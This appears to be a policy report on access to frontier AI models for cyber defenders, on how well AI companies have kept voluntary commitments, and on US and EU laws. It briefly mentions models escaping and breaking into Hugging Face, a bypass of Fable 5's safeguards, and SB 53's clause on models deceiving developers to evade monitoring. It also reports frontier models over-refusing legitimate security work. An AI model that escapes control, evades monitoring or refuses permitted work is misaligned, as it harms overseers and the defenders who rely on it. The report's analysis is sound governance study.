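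Control over access also gives the developers power in the security market, because a security company with the strongest models can offer services that its competitors cannot. In June, Axios described vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators rushing to get access, with Anthropic and OpenAI deciding who received it. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such work. Eight months later, Anthropic and OpenAI still ran their own programmes.

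### The government goes first

The US government has two arrangements for early access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, runs the older one. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their agreements.

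NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that specialists from other agencies can join the tests. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. But it has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University pointed out in Gold's (2026) *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that it also lacks permanent legal standing.

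Officials use these tests to learn what a model can do. The tests may lead to a useful warning, but they don't give a hospital access to try the model on its own network.

Executive Order 14409 comes closer to that. Under its voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

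The order's 30-day period gives the government access before outside defenders. Many accounts describe it as a period before public release, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the order's wording as "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The clause doesn't guarantee defenders any minimum lead over the public, so a developer could release a model to its partners one day and to everyone else the next without departing from it.

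The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. This is closer to what small defenders want, but officials decide when access to the models is appropriate.

### A framework that few people have read

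The agencies finished the detailed framework in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August officials went through the final text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. They did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

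The publicly known details come from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, describes a scheme that covers only closed models with leading abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, the models are kept in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

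Attendees could not scan or photograph the document. According to a September Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), companies were working largely from memory and still did not know who would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know one when they made it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

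Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which defenders benefit. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there were no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, also complained about hidden criteria and unnamed partners.

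Officials have a fair reason to classify the tests, since the details could show a hostile government which abilities worry them most. That reason hardly applies to a rule on which hospitals may request access.

Anthropic's programme is the clearest public example of joint selection. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and in August Anthropic was also working with officials to expand Glasswing. It is unclear whether this is formally part of the order's scheme. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which would give outside defenders access.

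### When access disappears

The directive of 12 June is the most serious interruption so far. Its ban on access by foreign nationals applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's employees, so it would have covered a French engineer at a hospital in Texas.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company had watched a demonstration of the suspected bypass of Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration uncovered only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the security professionals who signed the June open letter also wanted the controls lifted.

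Even if officials were right about Fable, this was a weak reason to interrupt Mythos 5. Anthropic had already vetted Mythos 5's users, and they had the abilities that Fable's safeguards block, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have had a separate concern about foreigners using Mythos, but it could have asked Anthropic to check the existing members, only a couple of hundred organisations.

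Ten days before the directive, Anthropic had begun admitting a group from more than 15 countries. But when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic's notice mentioned restored access only for American organisations.

In June, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a developer could keep serving American defenders under another such order. But the checks might make things worse for foreign defenders, because Americans who kept their access would have less reason to complain.

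Ordinary product decisions also cause smaller losses of access. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to customers it had already approved, and will remove it from its developer platform on 1 February 2027. It advises these customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. An organisation with Red can do that easily, but for a researcher who had the old model as an individual, the replacements may require a tier that individuals cannot apply for.

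### Refusals of legitimate work

A defender with an account in good standing can still be unable to use a frontier model for security work. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic had expected this when it released Fable 5, which passes risky cyber questions to an older model. Dianne Penn, a product manager there, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected.

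Vetting users reduces refusals but does not eliminate them. Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even to Red users. Such refusals are an annoyance during a planned test but can be much worse in an emergency, as Hugging Face found in July.

An organisation can limit that risk by applying before it needs access, but few small organisations will think of registering with an AI company until they are under attack. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an application but slow during a break-in.

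### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign defenders depend on the American government as well as the developer for access, and some have obtained it. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos Preview in the June expansion, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Poland's national response team had access to OpenAI's models for its work on MikroTik's routers. OpenAI said in April that it intended to widen access for democratic allies over time.

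Anthropic's current scheme also seems to expect applicants from abroad, since it accepts national identity cards, which the United States does not issue. But this access is not guaranteed. Reports on the White House framework leave open whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios, 2026).

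Excluding allies would also hurt Americans, since people all over the world run products such as the routers that the Polish team examined.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

The most developed proposal for opening up these decisions comes from Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute. Aspen Digital compares access to AI models with the early years of vulnerability disclosure, when researchers published flaws as they pleased and companies sometimes threatened those researchers. Published rules then made both sides more predictable. Aspen Digital proposes a similar practice for model access, called Responsible Advanced Access, and thinks it needs clarity more than licences or heavy regulation.

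They see three dangers in letting each developer decide who gets access. No company knows all the technology that matters, so whole industries may be left out. Organisations that don't get access cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections, and competitors that do get it gain an advantage. Developers may also release capabilities faster than defenders can use them.

All four authors work for Comcast, a large communications company that would be a natural candidate for early access, but their questions are good ones regardless. The three American schemes deal with them as follows.

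| Aspen Digital's question | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Detailed public requirements for each tier | General factors are public | No public criteria |
| What must participants do? | Meet listed security controls and test only with permission | Test only with permission, mainly for internal use | Not public for trusted partners |
| In what order do people get access? | By tier | By tier and by model | Government first, then partners |
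| Who coordinates? | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier | OpenAI | Several agencies |
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not clear |

On the first three questions, the companies are more open than the government. Anthropic's requirements in particular are specific enough for an applicant to know what to prepare. The companies' answers to the last two are less satisfactory, because each company writes the rules, applies them and judges complaints about itself. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

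Aspen Digital also wants participants to share what they learn with others in their industry. Glasswing's partners agreed to do so only "to the extent they're able", which gives a bank wide discretion to withhold what it learns.

The comparison with disclosure has a limit that the proposal does not address. Knowledge of a flaw does little harm once the maker has patched it and customers have installed the fix, but a model remains just as useful for attacking other people after a defender has finished with it. Rules that worked for sharing information may therefore be too relaxed for sharing a tool, and someone has to keep checking what users do with it.

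### Could the law create a right of access?

A law could go further than Aspen Digital and entitle some defenders to access the most capable models. The obvious objection is that each new user gives attackers another way in. They might set up a fake company, bribe an employee or steal a login, and someone has already gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.

The risk grows quickly with the number of organisations given access. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a year of letting an attacker use its account, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one such case among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 18% for 200 organisations and 86% for 2,000, and at 100,000 a case is practically certain. The consequences are limited, because the developer can close a stolen account once it notices, whereas it could never recall stolen model weights. But AISI's network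 was compromised in a median of 15 hours, so the developer would have to notice quickly.

This argument is convincing against giving every hospital a legal right to use an unrestricted model, but much weaker against a right to the results. A law could entitle any operator of critical infrastructure to regular scans or attack exercises on its own systems, carried out by the developer or an approved security firm. The hospital would receive the findings without having access to the model. Both companies already sell roughly this service, so they could not easily claim that it is too dangerous. A legislature would still have to decide who pays, and a rural hospital would probably need a subsidy.

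The law could give applicants for direct access a right to a fair decision rather than to a particular outcome. The developer would publish its criteria, reply within a fixed time, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company. Anthropic already publishes its criteria and sets itself targets for reply times. The appeal would be new, and it would need reviewers who understand the work and can see confidential evidence. CAISI could hear appeals, but it would first need more staff and a firm legal basis.

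Developers also need to be able to cut off a suspicious user immediately. A right of access could allow this if the developer had to justify the suspension within, say, a week. Banks similarly freeze suspicious payments before resolving any dispute about them, and most customers accept this.

A right against Anthropic alone would not have helped anyone in June, because the government gave the order. To prevent a repeat, the same law would also have to bind officials, perhaps by requiring them to give reasons and to let vetted defenders keep their access unless those defenders were themselves the danger. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No European law could give a hospital in Lyon the same protection, because an American developer would still have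 to obey American export controls.

Developers now tend to release a restricted version of a model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The law could require developers to give approved defenders the less restricted version no later than the public gets the restricted one. This need not delay any release, provided that defenders are vetted beforehand. A compulsory head start of several months, by contrast, would delay releases, which David Sacks and others fear.

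A developer could escape such a rule by not making a less restricted version. Large companies probably wouldn't do this, because they would give up a profitable product, but a smaller one might, to avoid the cost of vetting. The law would have to specify whether such a company must build a less restricted version for defenders.

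## How well voluntary commitments have been kept

Hospitals and maintainers would have little use for a legal right to support if developers reliably kept their promises. AI companies have made public promises to governments since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. Few concern help for outside defenders, so the record is only indirect evidence about programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, but it shows which kinds of promise companies tend to keep.

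### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Nobody cancelled the commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed a legal duty.

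*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had done to keep their commitments. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, then looked for evidence on each question in what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

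The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%.

Two of the commitments come fairly close to what defenders want. One was to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties. Companies averaged 34.4% on this, and eight scored zero. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it. The other was to share information about risks, and results on that varied a lot.

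| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Set up or join a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information on risks through a forum or mechanism | 7 of 16 |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 |

Every company got the point for joining because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Far fewer could show that they had shared anything. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the institute test their models, shared non-public information with the government.

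Even if the companies had kept every commitment, outside defenders would have gained little. The bounties covered flaws in the companies' own AI systems, and no company promised to tell software maintainers about flaws its models found in their code.

The scores are also limited because they measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but disclosed nothing would score zero on that commitment, while one that published a good policy and ignored it could get full marks. The average score for protecting weights was only 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Most companies, however, got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because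 they made no models that produce either.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models. The companies that signed first scored higher than those that signed later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were a better match for the commitments.

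Promises to help defenders should be easier to check than most other voluntary commitments, because the recipients know whether the help arrived. A water utility can tell whether it received the credits it was promised, while outsiders can't see whether a company monitors its own staff for spies.

### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risks and explained how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those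 thresholds. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Unlike the White House commitments, this promise had a deadline and required a framework that anyone could look for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks and have updated them since. But in February 2025, days after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. xAI had released only a draft by then. It said it would publish a final version within three months but did not publish one until August.

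By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents, and six companies had published nothing that qualified. The six included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still recommended that both publish a full framework.

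A deadline therefore got most of the companies to produce a document, some of them late, but it did much less to improve the contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are perhaps natural for a young industry measured against older ones. More seriously, the paper found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

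### Promises that companies rewrote

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the newest scorecard. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The scorecard also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These changes affect the central promise made in Seoul, which was to stop if the risks could not be controlled.

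The companies have a reasonable argument for the change, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind its rivals without reducing the danger much. But competition is strongest when a pause would matter most, so a pledge that depends on what rivals do tends to lapse when people need it. Defenders face the same risk when a developer promises to hold back a model while hospitals and software makers patch their systems. That promise is a small pause, and it will be hardest to keep when a rival is about to release a similar model.

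The grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. A different panel might well have given higher grades. However, anyone can check whether a company has changed its written policy by comparing the old and new texts.

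The nearest precedent for OpenAI's $1 billion pledge to defenders is a promise it made in July 2023. The company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune cited people familiar with it who said that it had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Part of the trouble was that outsiders couldn't tell how much computing power OpenAI owed the team in any given year, because the 20% might have been an annual share or a total spread over the four years.

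Both promises concern computing power that OpenAI itself measures. The $1 billion pledge has the advantage that its recipients are outside the company and can complain publicly if they get nothing.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

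The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Controls inside the company, which monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
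2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other layers.

All four concern a company's control of its own models. They would help outsiders indirectly if they prevented another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But no signatory promised to report a flaw to a maintainer, pay for a repair or give a hospital access to a model. The Accord also does not commit a company to warn the victim when a control fails.

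A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord also had no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

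| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

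The last of these is only a goal, since the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before any auditing had been done.

Most of these steps are easy to verify, an improvement on the 2023 commitments, but they may not change much. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, including controls meant to stop models from launching attacks. OpenAI's models got out in July even though the company had such controls.

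The auditor is the most promising part of the Accord, but much depends on what it may examine and who chooses it. The Accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Bill Wright of the data company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors need the underlying records, including those showing how models changed and what they did once deployed.

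*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the lowest level, which is the best the industry does now, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing, but their concern about who pays the auditor has good support from outside AI.

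In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller under a voluntary scheme, because in Gujarat the law required the audits and a regulator read the results. But the Accord has each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

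### Chemical plants that promised to do better

Older industries have much longer records with voluntary commitments. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association adopted it as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. They reported their own progress, and the programme did not require outside verification for well over a decade.

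In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They found no sign that members were cutting pollution faster, and some evidence that they were cutting it more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that between 1988 and 2001, joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. A likely reason is that the programme's good reputation protected members that did little.

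But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by 69% over the same period, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants.

The programme and the companies were the same, so the difference probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, kill its workers and make the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours and few people notice it. If AI companies behave similarly, they will do fairly well at keeping their own models contained, as called for in the Accord, and less well at paying to defend a small, little-known utility.

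The American association began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The pollution figures above stop in 2001, and emissions were already falling at both members and non-members, so lower emissions after 2005 would not by themselves be evidence that certification worked.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, provides a better test. A plant must pass an outside audit to be certified. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with environmental law. They tried to account for better-run plants being more likely to apply, though such adjustments are never perfect. The study suggests that an outside check can make a voluntary scheme work, at least where there is already a law to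 comply with.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The most successful example comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

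The institute rates each plant about every two years, after a visit by a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The chief executives hear the results at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings, so a poor one can cost money.

In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had less than one. Over the same period, plants went from producing 56% of their possible output to 88%. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and plants earn more when they run without interruption.

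In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees says he thinks operators took part so seriously because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten them all. He also shows that even this scheme, the best-known example of voluntary inspection, needed the regulator's legal power to get a stubborn member to change. The institute's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the management did little. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a scathing report, and the company's top executives left.

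AI developers are partly in the same position as the operators, because another break-in by an escaped model would hurt the whole industry's reputation and might bring strict laws for everyone. MeriTalk reports that Trump said the Accord's signatories would help police one another. The signatories have agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, but they have not agreed to inspect each other.

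AI developers would find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators did. In the 1980s most American power companies had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a visitor how they ran a reactor. OpenAI would lose a great deal if engineers from Anthropic or Google could study its training methods. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended an institute like the nuclear industry's for offshore drilling, but it recognised that competition among oil companies would be an obstacle and wanted the institute to supplement government inspection, not replace it. An independent inspector bound to secrecy could solve part of the problem for AI. But if its reports were kept from the public, as the nuclear institute's are, a hospital could not use them to check whether a developer had kept its commitments.

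### Why the threat of a law matters

Companies often regulate themselves partly to avoid stricter laws. Suppose that each year a law would cost a company *K* and keeping a promise would cost it *c*. If keeping the promise lowers the chance of the law from *p* to *q*, the company can expect to save money by keeping it when *c* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *K*.

As an invented example, suppose a law would cost a company $50 million a year and keeping a voluntary promise would cost it $8 million. If keeping the promise cuts the chance of the law from 40% to 20%, it saves the company an expected $10 million, so the company keeps it. If the law was unlikely to begin with, and the promise only cuts its chance from 10% to 5%, the expected saving is $2.5 million and the company has no such reason to keep it.

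John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found a similar pattern in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Around 1990, toxic emissions fell faster in American states where environmental groups had more members, which made strict laws more likely. This is only a correlation, and active local groups may also have shamed companies directly.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants from 1993 to 2003, including some that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat, and plants with a poor record were the least reliable. A company that promises only because an official has threatened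 it may do as little as it can. Regular inspection seems to work better than an ultimatum, and it leaves unwilling companies for the law to deal with.

Washington has put only weak and uneven legal pressure on AI companies. The June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the administration's approach as light regulation that relies on self-policing. The president's task force has to report on the risks of AI within 120 days of 4 October, around the start of February 2027 and just after the Accord's last date, so signatories that expect a critical report have some reason to be on time. Companies face almost no such pressure over their support for defenders, because no federal official has the job of checking whether OpenAI's credits reached a water utility.

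A company can also make a law less likely by lobbying against it, which may cost less than keeping a promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

### Scoring the promises of 2026

Companies were best at keeping promises that also served their own interests, such as preventing explosions or describing a new model. They were better at keeping promises that mostly benefited others when a breach would be clear, outsiders could check for one, and the company would face consequences. The table scores the three largest promises of 2026 on these tests, as a defender might. For each test, a promise gets 2 points if it fully meets the test, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.

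| | Open letter of August 2026 | OpenAI's $1 billion pledge | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | None (0) | $1 billion, but its real value is unclear (1) | None (0) |
| Deadline | None (0) | A target of six months for defenders to use it (1) | Dates for hiring auditors, none for finishing audits (1) |
| Beneficiary | Defenders short of resources, none with a claim (1) | Essential services and others short of money, none with a claim (1) | No outside defender (0) |
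| Outside checking | None (0) | None announced (0) | An auditor that the company hires (1) |
| Consequence of failure | Embarrassment (0) | Embarrassment (0) | Embarrassment (0) |
| Total out of 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Someone else might weigh the tests differently, and a low score does not mean the company will break its promise. OpenAI may well deliver the full $1 billion, but if it delivered only half, outsiders would probably not find out, and nobody could make it provide the rest.

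OpenAI could fix much of this without a new law. It could publish each month how many credits defenders had used, how many organisations had used them and what the credits cost to supply. It could also let an outside accountant chosen by someone else confirm the figures. If OpenAI set a firm end date as well, the pledge would score 7.

Putting a voluntary commitment in a contract could create a consequence for breaking it, because a utility can take a signed contract to court but not a public announcement. If OpenAI contracted to give the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center a fixed amount of training and access, the centre could plan around that support and sue if it stopped. The support would still be voluntary because OpenAI would have chosen to sign, and the contract would add little burden if the company already intends to keep its word.

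## What binding rules require, and what they have achieved

Unlike a contract, a statute binds developers without their agreement, but only to do what it specifies. The legislators who wrote the current laws on frontier AI were mostly thinking of dangers other than unpatched software.

A hypothetical case helps show how far those laws reach. A developer's model, searching public code, finds a serious flaw in a volunteer-maintained open-source library that thousands of products use to open compressed files. A specialist confirms the flaw, and as far as anyone knows, no attacker has found it. The developer could tell the volunteer immediately or do nothing.

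In December 2026, an American developer could do nothing and break none of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe. The table shows the developer's position under each law, including two that apply only if it has built the library into one of its own products.

| Law | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | None |
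| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | None | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nobody | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | None | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | The maintainer, if the developer's own product contains the library | On identifying the flaw, with no fixed number of days | Up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's vulnerability rules | The maintainer and the industry ministry, if the developer supplies a product in China that contains the library | Immediately for the maintainer, 48 hours for the ministry | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

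Ordinary American liability law is unlikely to fill the gap. Courts do not generally require people to warn others of a danger they did not create, and the developer only found this flaw.

### Incident reports in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and makes them report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

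- someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident of certain kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

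Finding a flaw in a compression library is none of these. An attack that uses the flaw often would not count either. If a criminal directed a model to shut down a hospital's network and a patient died, nobody would have lost control of the model, because it would have done what its user asked. One death is also far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's definition and differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines and penalties.

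| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
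| First public summary of reports | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report.

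The penalties are small for the companies that do face them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity would probably hurt more, but the reports are exempt from public records laws, and officials may share them only with other parts of government. None of the laws requires a state office to warn a maintainer or a victim.

The computing threshold may also become outdated. If a developer reaches the same hacking ability with computing below the threshold, its model falls outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

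The same laws can still make a voluntary promise binding. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company does not follow its own framework. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would report every confirmed critical flaw to the maintainer within seven days, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California each time it failed to do so. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in them to check each year that they comply.

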